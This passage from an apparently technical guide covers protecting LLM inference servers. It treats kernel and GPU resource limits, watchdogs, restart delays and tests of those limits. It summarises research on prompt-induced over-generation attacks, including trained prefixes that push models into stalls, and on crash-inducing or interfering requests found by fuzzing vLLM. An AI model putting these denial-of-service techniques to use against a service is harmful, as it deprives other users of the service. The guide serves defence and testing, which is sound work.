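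The operator should first disconnect the server from the network. Anyone who intends to investigate the break-in must copy the memory before switching the machine off, because a miner that has deleted its own file may exist nowhere else. The operator then erases the entire disk, including the boot files, and reinstalls the system from a trusted source. On a rented machine, this means deleting it and starting a new one from an image that predates the break-in. The operator can restore model files only if their hashes match the recorded ones. In a Ray cluster, every other machine needs the same checks, since the intruder may have reached them through the scheduler.

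## Enforcing limits from outside the process, and restarting after a kill

Monitoring can reveal a program that uses too many resources, but only if someone is watching. The operating system, the GPU and the cluster can enforce limits automatically, even when the program has stopped working properly.

### Limits inside and outside the engine

A limit inside a program works only if the program runs the code that checks it. While vLLM's event loop was copying a request with an enormous `n`, a timeout in the same loop could not have fired. The reasoning budgets that vLLM accepted and then ignored had a similar weakness, because nothing outside the engine checked them. An intruder who can run code in the process can also change its limits.

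The gateway runs outside the engine, but it has access only to requests. *VRAM exhaustion on model-serving infrastructure*, an entry in the threat catalogue of FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists configuration changes, aggressive caching and memory leaks in serving libraries as causes of GPU memory exhaustion. Its controls are firewalls and rate limits at the gateway, monitoring, and alerts. These would not stop a leak, which can grow while every request stays within its limits.

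Outer limits, however, apply to the whole process. The kernel can detect that a process holds 40 GB, but not which of the 32 answers it is generating caused the problem. The engine can end a single answer, whereas a kernel kill loses all 32. The operator should therefore set the outer limits slightly higher than the inner ones, so that they take effect only in cases the inner ones miss.

| Limit | Applies to | What happens when a program reaches it |
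|---|---|---|
| Processor time (`cpu.max`) | Control group | The kernel pauses the group until the next period |
| Memory, soft (`memory.high`) | Control group | The kernel slows the group and reclaims memory |
| Memory, hard (`memory.max`) | Control group | The kernel kills a process in the group, or all of them |
| Process count (`pids.max`) | Control group | The kernel refuses new processes and threads |
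| Address space | One process | The kernel refuses the allocation |
| Total processor time | One process | The kernel kills the process |
| Namespace quota | Part of a Kubernetes cluster | Kubernetes refuses new containers |
| Job deadline | One job | Kubernetes ends the job's containers |

### Control groups

A control group is a set of processes whose combined resource use Linux measures and limits. Any process that a member starts joins the same group, so a program cannot avoid the limit by splitting its work among child processes. The operator rarely needs to create groups by hand, because container systems do it, as does systemd, which manages services on most Linux machines. The operator of the model checker described earlier can start the loader through either one with a memory limit of 36 GB.

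When a group reaches its hard memory limit, the kernel first tries to free some of the group's memory, for example by discarding file contents that it can read again from disk. If that fails, the out-of-memory killer ends a process inside the group. The Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2* states that the killer never ends a process outside the group in this case. An inference engine outside the group therefore keeps running.

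By default, the kernel may kill only one process in a group. A loader with four workers could lose one while the other three wait for it indefinitely. Setting `memory.oom.group` makes the kernel kill the whole group. Swap space has a separate limit, which is off by default, so on a machine with swap the operator has to set both the memory and swap limits.

The soft limit never causes a kill. The kernel documentation recommends it when an outside program monitors the group and can relieve the memory pressure. Without such a program, a loader that cannot free memory may run very slowly for hours. The supervisor could set the soft limit at 34 GB and the hard limit at 36 GB, and log a warning when the loader exceeds the soft limit.

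A control group also has a file that records its highest memory use so far, which is the loading peak the operator needs for the memory budget. Another file counts the processes that an out-of-memory killer has ended, so the supervisor can check whether exit code 137 meant a lack of memory.

The processor limit sets how much processor time a group may use in each period, which is normally 100 milliseconds long. If the operator of a 16-core server limited the chat page's container to one core, a miner that got into it could use at most a sixteenth of the server's processor time. The group's count of throttled time would also rise all day, which is suspicious for a page that normally needs little computation.

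The same kind of limit can hurt the engine. If eight busy threads share an allowance of four cores, they use up their 400 milliseconds of processor time in the first 50 milliseconds of each 100-millisecond period, then wait for the other 50. The GPU misses more than two 20-millisecond decoding steps during that pause. A processor weight is safer for the engine because it divides time only when groups compete. With a weight of 1,000 against one other group at the default of 100, the engine gets about 91 per cent of a contested processor. But a weight does little against a miner at night, when the engine leaves the cores idle.

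The process limit stops a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting copies of itself. According to the kernel documentation, a fork bomb is likely to run out of process slots before it reaches a memory limit. The process limit also counts threads, and an engine can have hundreds, so a limit that suits a small tool can prevent the engine from starting.

### Limits on single processes

Linux can also limit each process separately, an older method that needs no control groups. The inference engine mistral.rs, which can run Python code written by the model, uses both methods, according to the *Sandbox* part of its manual. By default, it limits that code to 2,048 MB of memory, 300 seconds of processor time, 64 additional processes and files of up to 256 MB.

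The memory and time limits apply to each process separately. If the code started 64 processes, each could reserve 2,048 MB, for a total of 128 GB, twice the example server's RAM. Each child process starts its own count of processor seconds, so a program that keeps replacing itself with a new child can avoid ever reaching the 300-second limit. A control group prevents the memory problem by counting the memory of all the processes together, and a deadline on the whole group prevents the time problem.

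mistral.rs creates a control group only if the system allows it to, and silently skips this step otherwise. On macOS it accepts the memory, processor and process limits in its configuration but does not enforce them. Programs that use the engine through its Python interface get no sandbox at all unless they supply a policy. An operator cannot assume that a limit exists because it appears in a configuration file, and should look at the running process's control group.

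The per-process memory limit counts reserved addresses, whether or not the program uses them. GPU programs reserve very large address ranges when they start, so a limit that suits ordinary Python code usually prevents them from running. A control group is the better choice for the engine itself.

### Container and cluster quotas

Kubernetes runs containers on many machines, grouped into pods of one or a few containers that run together. It applies an operator's processor and memory limits through control groups on each machine. A container that reaches its processor limit slows down, and one that reaches its memory limit is killed. A container without limits can use any spare capacity on its machine.

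A namespace quota limits the total resources that a group of users can request. Suppose the chat service has a quota of two GPUs. If an intruder with the service's cluster credentials tried to start ten more GPU containers for mining, Kubernetes would refuse any that would take the total above two. The quota can also block a normal update, because it starts the new copy of the engine before stopping the old one. The operator needs quota for a spare GPU or has to accept a short outage.

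Operators can set a deadline for jobs that should finish, such as converting a model or summarising a collection of documents. Kubernetes sets none by default. A conversion that normally takes 20 minutes might get an hour, to allow for a slow disk.

### Sharing a GPU

The ordinary memory controller limits host memory but not memory on a separate graphics card, so an engine in a container with 16 GB of RAM can still fill an 80 GB GPU. How well the operator can protect GPU programs from one another depends mainly on how the programs share the card.

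| Arrangement | Can one program use up another's GPU memory? | Can one program's GPU fault end another's work? |
|---|---|---|
| One program per GPU | No | No |
| Time-slicing | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Yes, unless the operator sets memory limits | Yes, in most cases |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | No | No, except when the whole card fails |

A container that requests a GPU from Kubernetes normally gets exclusive access to it. Kubernetes enforces this only for containers it manages, so a program started directly on the machine could still use the card. Nvidia's exclusive-process mode prevents this by letting only one process at a time use the GPU for computation. If the inference engine is already running, a miner that tries to use the GPU gets an error. If the miner starts first, the engine fails, which the operator will notice. The mode resets on reboot, so a startup script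 has to set it again.

With time-slicing, several programs take turns on one GPU but share its memory, so the first to request memory can take all of it. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* states that this method isolates neither memory nor faults. The GPU divides its time equally among processes, and a container may start any number of them. If a miner runs nine processes beside an engine with one, and all ten are busy, the engine gets a tenth of the GPU's time. NVIDIA's monitoring exporter also cannot link its readings to containers under time-slicing, which makes the miner harder to trace.

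NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several programs on a GPU at the same time, so small programs can use capacity that would otherwise sit idle. An operator can cap each program's GPU memory, and allocations beyond the cap fail. Faults are a bigger problem because MPS passes all the programs' work through one shared context. According to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, a fatal fault in one program stops every program on the same GPU. If any of those programs also uses a second GPU, the fault spreads to the programs there. MPS then accepts no new programs until all the affected ones have exited, so one that hangs can delay recovery for everyone.

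Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS*, classified 19 fault scenarios in Nvidia's software. Fourteen concern memory access, such as reading outside an allocated array, and five concern errors in the processor cores. They changed the open part of the driver so that a memory fault ends only the program that caused it. They cite a study of 2.1 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 in which memory faults made up 94 per cent of all faults, so the change addresses most of them. It is a research prototype, however, and an operator would have to run a modified kernel module. Nvidia's *Common Tasks* describes partial isolation for core errors, starting with driver version r610, when each program has its own fixed set of cores. Those cores stay idle when their program has no work.

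NVIDIA introduced Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) for cloud companies whose customers share hardware. It divides a card into as many as seven parts, each with its own processors and path to memory. A program in one part cannot fill another's memory or slow it by overloading the memory connections. An overheated card or an uncorrectable hardware error still stops all the parts.

The parts come in a few fixed sizes. Splitting an 80 GB card into seven gives each part about 10 GB, too little for the example model's 16 GB of weights. Two halves of 40 GB work, but each needs its own copy of the weights. At 90 per cent memory use, each half has 20 GB left for its cache, or about 152,000 tokens. Under the earlier limits, each half can handle 11 full-size requests, for a total of 22, compared with 32 on the undivided card. Splitting the card makes sense despite this loss if the halves serve customers who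 do not trust each other. A service with one model and one group of users gains little from splitting.

### The control group for GPU memory

Linux 6.14 added `dmem`, a control group for device memory. The kernel cannot count memory on a graphics card by itself, so the card's driver has to report each allocation. The kernel documentation's example uses `xe`, Intel's driver. Nvidia added support for its cards in version 13.4 of CUDA, its software for computing on GPUs. NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit Release Notes* (2026) for that version are dated 16 July. According to NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Update 1*, the new features need driver branch R615 or later. Many servers therefore do not have them yet.

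Nvidia's *MPS v3 Memory Partitioning* describes two thresholds for each group. If an allocation would exceed the hard limit, it fails with an out-of-memory error and the program can carry on. A program above its soft limit is borrowing memory that belongs to others, and it keeps running until another program within its own soft limit needs the space. The MPS server then kills one of the borrowers. On kernels older than 6.14, Nvidia's driver counts memory use itself.

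Suppose two engines share an 80 GB card, each with a soft limit of 40 GB and a hard limit of 60 GB. Engine A reserves 55 GB when it starts. Engine B holds 20 GB and asks for 10 GB more, which does not fit. Since B is within its soft limit and A is over its own, the server kills A, and A's users lose their answers. An engine that reserves its cache at startup would constantly be at risk of this. It is safer to set each engine's soft and hard limits to the same value and keep the sum of the engines' hard limits below the card's capacity.

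The feature does not work with MIG, and it does not fully count managed memory, which the driver moves between the host and the GPU as needed. Docker creates a new group for each container, so a limit on the parent group may not reach the container, and the operator has to find the container's own group after it starts. By then an engine may already have reserved its memory. If a container with a soft limit crashes, the parent group also keeps the memory reserved for it, so four crashes with a 20 GB soft limit would leave 80 GB reserved for containers that no longer exist. Nvidia calls the driver's own counting "most reliable today" for servers on which unrelated workloads share a parent group.

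Limits on host memory can also fail on machines whose processor and GPU share one memory. In the forum post *【Urgent】DGX Spark (GB10 UMA) NIM Container Memory Runaway*, a user set Docker's memory limit to 80 GB and saw memory use pass 120 GB, because the GPU's allocations bypassed the control group. An older post, *Cuda unified memory usage is not accounted by linux cgroup*, reports a test program that exceeded a 500 MB limit in a similar way. Each is one user's report, and the older one involved a driver several versions old. On such a machine, the operator should test the limit with a program that allocates GPU memory, and set the engine's own memory share conservatively.

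### Warning signals and forced kills

The out-of-memory killer enforces a memory limit by sending SIGKILL (signal 9) without warning. Deadlines, failed health checks and planned updates usually begin with SIGTERM, a signal that requests that a program stop and that the program can handle. If the program is still running when a grace period ends, SIGKILL follows. According to DZone's *Kubernetes*, Kubernetes first takes a pod off the list of those that receive requests, then runs any clean-up command the operator has defined, sends SIGTERM, and kills whatever remains after the grace period. The default grace period is 30 seconds, according to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*.

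At 50 tokens a second, 30 seconds is enough for answers with at most 1,500 tokens left. A grace period of 90 seconds would let every running answer finish during an update, if the engine keeps working after the warning. But 90 seconds is too long for a process that is out of control. In the earlier example of a request with a huge `n`, host memory ran out after 22 seconds, before even the default period would have ended. Kubernetes allows a separate, shorter period for containers that fail a health check.

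If a container starts with a shell script that launches the engine, the script may receive SIGTERM without passing it on, and the engine then keeps working until SIGKILL cuts off its answers. According to Rackspace's *CrashLoopBackOff in Kubernetes*, exit code 143 means that SIGTERM ended a process that did not handle it. If every routine update ends with 137 instead, the code for a forced kill, the operator should check whether the signal reaches the engine.

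The supervisor should kill the whole control group, because an engine often has a separate worker process for each GPU and an agent's tool may have started other programs. Killing only the parent can leave these processes running unsupervised. Linux can kill every process in a control group in one operation. This also makes a task deadline apply to background jobs that an agent starts, directly or indirectly, because they belong to the same group.

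To stop a program under MPS safely, the operator first asks the MPS server to end the program's GPU work, waits for confirmation, and then sends SIGKILL. Nvidia warns that ending a program by a signal while it still has work on the GPU can corrupt the other programs or make them hang, after which the operator has to restart them all. An out-of-memory kill skips the first two steps, so a host memory limit that protects an ordinary server could damage the other programs on a shared GPU. This is another reason not to run untrusted code under MPS.

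### Memory that stays occupied, and lost work

The driver normally frees a program's GPU memory when the program ends. The memory can stay occupied if a worker process survives, or if a process is stuck in a driver call, because even SIGKILL takes effect only when the call returns. Programs can also share GPU memory, which stays allocated until the last one releases it. If the new engine starts before the memory is freed, it may fail for lack of memory or start with a tiny cache.

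Before restarting the engine, the supervisor should check that free GPU memory covers the engine's memory budget. If it doesn't, the supervisor might wait 30 seconds, kill any processes left in the old control group, and check again. If the memory is still occupied, the options are to reset the GPU, which requires stopping every program that uses it, or to reboot the machine.

A forced restart of the example server can interrupt 32 answers. If each is half finished, users lose 64,000 tokens, which took the server about 40 seconds to produce. Reloading then takes two minutes, in which the server could have produced another 192,000 tokens. Cancelling the request that caused the trouble almost always loses less output, so operators should kill the server only after cancellation has failed.

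### A watchdog on another machine

A watchdog is a program that checks whether another program is still working and restarts it if not. A watchdog on the same machine as the inference engine catches most crashes and hangs, but it fails if the machine does, and a shortage of memory or processor time can also stop it. The operator can reduce the risk from memory shortages by giving the watchdog a protected amount of memory in its own control group and exempting it from the out-of-memory killer. The engine must not have this exemption, because the kernel would then spare it even when its control group exceeds the memory limit.

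In Kubernetes, an agent on each machine restarts failed containers, and if the whole machine dies, central software marks its pods for removal after a timeout, according to the Kubernetes project. An operator with a single server can run a small watchdog on a cheap machine elsewhere that restarts the server through the cloud provider or a remote power switch. If the link between the two machines fails, the watchdog may restart a healthy server, so it should first confirm the failure from a second location. The watchdog's credentials can be used to switch the service off, so they need as much protection as an administrator's.

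The choice of test matters because a busy server can look like a dead one. Suppose the watchdog sends a short question every 15 seconds, waits ten seconds for the answer, and restarts the engine after three failures. With 32 full-size answers running and more requests waiting, the test question could stay in the queue for 80 seconds. The watchdog would then kill a healthy engine when it was busiest, and could do so again when the waiting users returned two minutes later. A better test is whether the gateway has received no tokens for a minute while requests are running. This would still detect a blocked event loop.

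A watchdog can also restart an engine endlessly without any attack. If it restarts the engine after 90 seconds of failed health checks and the model takes 120 seconds to load, the engine never finishes starting. Kubernetes has a separate startup check for this, which should allow at least twice the normal loading time.

### Restart delays and crashing requests

An attacker who finds a request that crashes the engine can keep the service down by resending it after each restart. If the model takes two minutes to reload, this requires only 30 requests an hour, far below ordinary rate limits.

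Kubernetes waits longer before each restart when a container keeps failing. GoLinuxCloud's *Fix Kubernetes CrashLoopBackOff Errors* says the default delay starts at 10 seconds and doubles up to a maximum of five minutes, with a reset after the container has run for ten minutes. The delays limit how often a broken program rereads its model file from shared storage, and give people time to look at the logs. They do not help against deliberate crashes. If the model takes two minutes to load after each delay, an attacker can keep the service down for about 22 minutes with six requests, and after that needs only one request every seven minutes to keep it down.

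Kubernetes 1.36 lets the operator lower the maximum restart delay on each machine. With a maximum of one minute, the attacker would need to send a request every three minutes. AdminsChoice's *CrashLoopBackOff in Kubernetes* warns that a slow crash cycle can look like an intermittent outage, since the service seems to recover every few minutes. Alerts should therefore count restarts, for example three in an hour, and also check whether the service is up.

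The gateway can worsen the damage if it resends failed requests automatically. With four copies of the engine and three retries, one bad request could crash all four within seconds. When an engine dies, the gateway should return an error for every request in progress there and let users resend them. Programs that retry automatically should wait for a random time that grows with each attempt, or the lost requests will all return as soon as the engine is ready.

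Users may resend the bad request themselves, so the gateway also needs a record of what was running at each crash. Before it forwards a request, it can save the sender's account and a fingerprint of the content. If the same fingerprint was present at two crashes, the gateway rejects any request that matches it. An attacker can avoid a match by changing a word each time, but the saved account still links the requests.

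Suppose the attacker and 31 others, chosen at random from the 500 users, have a request running at each crash. The first crash leaves 31 innocent suspects. On average, about two of them are also present at the second crash, and 0.12 are present at all three. After three crashes the attacker's account is usually the only one left. The method works less well if a few people use the service constantly or if the attacker changes accounts, so a person should review the result before blocking anyone permanently.

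Until the cause is clear, the engine can restart with fewer features. After two crashes in ten minutes, for example, the gateway could refuse attachments and custom output formats and lower the maximum prompt length, and most people would still get answers. If the crashes began with a new model file or engine version, restarting will repeat them, and the supervisor should roll back to the last version that ran for a day without trouble.

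### Spare copies

A spare copy of the engine, already loaded on another GPU, can take over in seconds, but it costs as much to rent as the main server. It protects well against accidents such as a failed card. It adds little protection against a deliberate crash, because an attacker who needed one request every two minutes now needs two requests in that time.

Spare copies help more if each serves different users. With 500 users divided evenly among four copies, one account can crash only the copy that serves its group of 125. The gateway must not send that group to the other copies during the outage, or the crashing request will move with them. An operator might still reroute paying customers, who are easier to identify and have more to lose. The copies should run on different machines, and a new model or engine version should go to one copy first so that a bad file doesn't stop all four.

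Liu and colleagues tried to reduce the hardware needed for a spare by placing it on the same GPU as the main engine. Their standby process is already running and shares the engine's GPU memory, so it does not have to load the weights or keep a second copy. In one of their tests, the service returned to its earlier speed 355 milliseconds after a fault, whereas an ordinary reload takes minutes. If the GPU itself fails, the standby fails too. Resuming the interrupted requests could repeat the crash, so after a suspected attack the standby should take over the weights but start with an empty queue.

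### When the administrator account is lost

All the limits on the server itself depend on its administrator account being secure. Someone who controls that account can raise a control group's limits, move a miner out of its group, stop the local watchdog, change the GPU's partitions or load a kernel module. SANSAR, the software that falsified GPU readings, needed administrator rights for its rootkit.

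Containers weaken this boundary because they share the host's kernel. GPU threats presented at the Southern California Linux Expo included critical flaws in the toolkit that gives containers access to GPUs. An attacker could use these flaws to take over the host and copy another customer's model weights from its memory. An operator who runs code from strangers can put it in a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. The virtual machine's administrator can change the limits inside it, but the host still controls how much memory and how many processors and GPUs it gets. The virtual machine needs a whole GPU or a hardware partition, and its kernel uses some memory that would otherwise be available to the model.

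After an intruder takes over the inference server, only the limits enforced on other systems still hold: the separate firewall, the provider's cap on the number of machines, the remote watchdog and the power switch. Cluster quotas also fail if the intruder finds cluster administrator credentials on the server. The operator should therefore keep the cloud account's password and the watchdog's keys off the server, and make sure the server's own credentials don't allow it to raise its spending limit.

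## Testing that the limits hold

Operators need to test every limit, because a configured limit can fail silently. They also need to check how often the limits stop legitimate work. Two published benchmarks help with part of this by measuring how readily a model generates far too much text.

### Long answers to ordinary requests

*BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) tests whether people can get very long answers from a model without any special technique. It covers nine types of plain-language request for too much text, such as a huge number of items or a story with no end. The researchers used GPT-4o to generate more than 300 prompts of each type from their descriptions and examples.

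The researchers used 100 prompts of each type and 100 ordinary ones from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. Each model answered every prompt four times, with a limit of 5,000 tokens per answer. The nine models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Claude Sonnet model and six open models with three to nine billion parameters.

The benchmark's main measure, the cap-saturation rate, is the share of answers that reach 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 tokens, where 5,000 is the full allowance. All nine models wrote longer answers to the benchmark's prompts than to ordinary ones. Answers reached the limit most often when the prompt demanded a fixed, very large amount of text or asked for text that splits into unusually many tokens.

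GPT-5's answers to ordinary prompts averaged 1,933 tokens. Because answers were limited to 5,000 tokens, at least 23 per cent of them must have been longer than 1,000. For GPT-5, this contradicts Feiglin and colleagues' statement that answers to ordinary prompts rarely passed any threshold.

Some models refused a request and then wrote thousands of tokens, so a tester should count tokens rather than refusals. Output length from the Llama models and Gemini sometimes varied by more than 1,000 tokens between runs of the same prompt, so one run per prompt is not enough.

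### The over-generation factor and the stall rate

*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, published in December 2025, uses two other measures:

over-generation factor = tokens in the answer ÷ tokens in the model's context window

stall rate = answers that reach the token cap without an end token ÷ all answers

Suppose a model with a context window of 4,096 tokens and an output cap of 16,384 tokens gives ten answers. Four run to the cap, a factor of 4 each, and the other six end normally after 2,048 tokens, a factor of 0.5 each. The average factor is (4 × 4 + 6 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 1.9, and the stall rate is 40 per cent.

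The researchers built two attackers that could only send prompts and read the answers. One searched for prefixes of three to seven English words and kept the ones that produced the longest answers. The other trained a small neural network to write prefixes of up to 64 tokens. The table compares the trained network's prefixes with the same starting prompt alone, over 1,000 runs per model.

| Model | Average factor, no prefix | Average factor, with prefix | Stall rate, no prefix | Stall rate, with prefix |
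|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.66 | 2.70 | 2.3% | 46.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.36 | 2.04 | 0.2% | 28.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Pythia's answers became almost twice as long while its stall rate fell, so neither measure can replace the other. The word search was less effective than the trained network. It raised Phi-3's average factor to 1.39, against 0.27 for ordinary instructions, but on DeepSeek-Coder it averaged 0.49, about the same as random short words (0.50). All the models date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 13 billion parameters, and the researchers do not know whether the results extend to larger ones.

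The over-generation factor is awkward to use on a working service because it depends on the size of the model's context window. A 16,384-token answer has a factor of 4 on a model with a 4,096-token window but 0.125 on one with a 131,072-token window. In vLLM the factor never exceeds 1, because the engine ends an answer when the window is full. The stall rate is easier to use, since on the example service it is the share of answers that end at the 4,000-token cap.

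### What the benchmarks leave out

Both benchmarks measure the length of individual answers, so they cannot show whether a long answer delays other users. Wang and colleagues found that on vLLM it causes little delay until the key-value cache fills. Neither benchmark covers file loading, agents or miners.

A request can also block other users without looking unusual. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuzzer, a program that tries many varied inputs and watches for failures. This one varies the timing of requests, cancels some and disconnects others. It found 15 suspected faults in vLLM and SGLang, another inference engine, and the developers have confirmed ten of them.

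In one experiment on vLLM, eight clients sent ordinary requests while an attacker repeatedly sent the same valid request, one at a time. Before the attack, the median wait for a first token was 12 milliseconds. During the 47-minute attack, only 16 ordinary requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The server reported no error and recovered when the attacker stopped. Zhao and colleagues withheld the exact settings but describe the interference as "multi-completion", so the example gateway's limit of one answer per prompt would probably have blocked the attack.

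*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) found that more than 35 per cent of bugs cause something other than a crash, such as a hang or a wrong output. A tester therefore needs to send ordinary requests before, during and after each test, compare their waiting times, and record a failure if the server stays up but stops answering.

### Seven tests on a separate copy

The operator should run the tests on a copy of the service that no user depends on, with its own GPU, database, keys and spending limit. The copy needs the same engine version, driver and settings as the real service, since *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* attributes 29 per cent of errors to compatibility problems with the environment. At $3 an hour for a rented GPU, four hours of testing costs about $12.

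The table uses the example limits from earlier sections. The times are reasonable starting values that the operator can adjust after measuring a healthy system.

| What the test does | Limit that should act | Time allowed | Sign that it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits a model file that declares an array far larger than its data | Header check | 1 second | The log gives the reason for refusal, and the loader never starts |
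| Sends a request with an extreme value for one option | Gateway's maximum for that option | 1 second | HTTP 400 with the limit in the message, and no new request in the engine |
| Asks for an answer longer than the cap | Token cap of 4,000 | 90 seconds once the answer starts | Finish reason "length" and a count of exactly 4,000 tokens |
| Disconnects a client halfway through an answer | Cancellation by the gateway and the engine | 2 seconds, or 12 if the gateway waits for phones to reconnect | The number of running requests falls by one, and the engine produces no more tokens |
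| Gives an agent a tool that always returns the same result | Limit on repeated calls | Before the fourth identical call | The log shows three calls and the reason for stopping |
| Runs a program that uses more memory than its ceiling | Control group's hard limit of 36 GB | 5 seconds after reaching the ceiling | Exit code 137, a higher kill count for the group, and an engine that still answers |
| Starts a harmless, unapproved program that tries to use the GPU | Container without GPU access, or exclusive-process mode | 1 second | The program gets an error, and GPU memory use does not change |

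The memory test has to write to the memory it requests, because a program that only reserves 40 GB may never trigger the control group's limit. The operator should start the GPU test program both from the chat page's container and directly on the host, because different limits apply in each.

vLLM's counters provide several of the signs. vLLM's *Production Metrics* lists the number of running requests, the share of the cache in use, and the values of `n` and the token cap that requests asked for. If an extreme `n` appears there, the request got past the gateway. NVIDIA's *vLLM Observability* shows a counter of finished requests with a separate total for the reason "length". For the disconnection test, vLLM Doctor's *Metrics*, the manual of a diagnostic tool, lists "abort" among the reasons.

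Each test also needs a run with the limit switched off. If the same sign still appears, something other than the limit caused it. With the token cap off, for example, a long answer should continue until the three-minute deadline ends it, so this run also tests the deadline. The operator should then repeat the option test by sending the request straight to the engine, which has its own maximum. They should also repeat the file test through every function that loads models, because the first Keras fix missed a second loading path.

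Passing one test is weak evidence that a limit holds, because the limit may work only some of the time. A limit that fails one time in ten has a 35 per cent chance of passing ten tests in a row, but only a 4 per cent chance of passing 30. Running 30 long answers at once on the example server takes little more time than running one, and it also tests the limit under load. When a failure appears, Zhao and colleagues replay the same requests with the same timing and accept a cache fault only if it recurs in at least two thirds of the replays. This requires a timed record of every request, since one crash they found on SGLang needed a particular combination of requests that were each harmless alone.

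Existing tools can do some of this testing. RAND's *Misuse-Resilience Testing* lists Toxiproxy, which simulates bad network connections, and JMeter, which generates traffic. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* includes one test for resource exhaustion and another for the limits on agents. OWASP's separate guide, *AI security testing*, leaves out conventional security testing, so an operator who follows only that guide could miss the tests for the memory ceiling and the unapproved program.

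### Measuring honest work cut off

Strict limits will pass all seven tests even if they make the service useless, so the operator also has to measure the opposite error:

rate of wrongly ended work = useful jobs that a limit ended ÷ all useful jobs

Suppose 200 of the example service's 10,000 daily answers end at the token cap. A staff member reads a random 50 of them and judges that 30 were useful answers cut short. This suggests that the cap cuts short about 120 useful answers a day, or roughly 1.2 per cent of all answers. With a sample of 50, the true number could easily be between 90 and 150. If privacy rules prevent staff from reading conversations, the number of people who press "continue" or resend the question gives a rougher estimate.

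Whoever reads the sample has to judge the answer as well as the sender's intention. In the black-box benchmark, ordinary instructions produced more than 4,096 tokens in 4.0 per cent of runs on Phi-3 and 4.7 per cent on Llama-2-7B. Some of those answers may have been useful, but small models also ramble or repeat themselves without any attack. Stopping a loop is not an error, even if an honest user's request started it.

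The engine's counters miss jobs that other limits end. The gateway refuses some requests before they reach the engine, and the engine may record an answer cancelled by a deadline as a user disconnecting. The gateway, agent program and supervisor should therefore each record which limit ended a job. The operator also needs a separate rate of wrongly ended jobs for each type of work. If a service handles 9,900 chat questions and 100 agent tasks a day, and the limits wrongly end 30 of the agent tasks, the overall rate is only 0.3 per cent, but the rate for agent tasks is 30 per cent.

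Counting interrupted jobs and output tokens does not detect a loss of quality. Feiglin and colleagues added a sentence to each prompt asking for a concise answer, which shortened the longest answers on most models. They then had another model grade the answers to ordinary prompts. Gemini's average answer fell from 647 tokens to 51, but the share of complete answers fell from 93 to 55 per cent. GPT-5's answers became 29 per cent shorter with no loss of quality.

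### Setting an acceptable rate

A percentage is easier to judge when converted to interruptions per person. Each user of the example service asks about 600 questions a month, so at a rate of 1.2 per cent the cap would cut off about seven of their answers. If the operator decides that one a month is acceptable, the target is 1 in 600, or 0.17 per cent, which is about 17 answers a day across the service.

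To find the cap that meets this target, the operator has to know how long the shortened answers would have been. One way to find out is to spend a week giving a random 5 per cent of requests a cap of 8,000 tokens and a longer deadline. That produces about 3,500 answers, and the right cap is roughly the length that only six useful ones exceed. Six is too few for a precise figure but enough to distinguish a rate of 0.2 per cent from one of 2 per cent.

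Suppose the result is 6,000 tokens. A full-size request then takes 14,000 tokens of cache, so the server can safely handle 27 at once instead of 32. In return, about 100 fewer answers would be interrupted each day. That is worthwhile on a server that is rarely full, but perhaps not on one where people already queue every morning.

The target should depend on how much harm an interruption does. A chat user can press "continue", so one interruption a month is a small nuisance. An interrupted agent can waste an hour of paid work, so its target should be much lower. The check on model files can be much stricter, because if it wrongly refuses one file in 20, a staff member spends a few minutes inspecting the file and no user notices.

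### When to repeat the tests

After an engine upgrade, the operator should run all seven tests before the new version serves users, because defaults change between releases, and metrics can too. When vLLM's developers deprecate a metric, they hide it in the next minor version and remove it in the one after. An alert that depends on that metric then receives no data, which can look as if nothing is wrong.

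The cap, agent and memory tests need to be rerun for each new model, along with the measurement of how much legitimate work is cut off. Answer lengths differ greatly between models. On the ordinary prompts in *BenchOverflow*, the Claude model averaged 310 tokens and GPT-5 averaged 1,933, so a cap that suits the Claude model may be far too low for GPT-5. A new model may also have a longer default context window, and Red Hat recommends setting a maximum length when the default could cause memory problems.

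When a new advisory appears, the operator checks whether the installed version is affected. After an update, a test on the copy should confirm that the server now refuses the input that triggers the fault, on every route that could receive it. The operator can keep this test with the others in case a later version brings the fault back.

Restarts and settings changes can also affect the limits. For example, exclusive-process mode resets when the machine reboots, so the GPU test belongs in the startup routine. Running all the tests every month would catch changes that nobody recorded. How often the limits wrongly end legitimate work also needs a monthly check, even if the software stays the same, because users may start asking for longer reports or pasting in longer documents.
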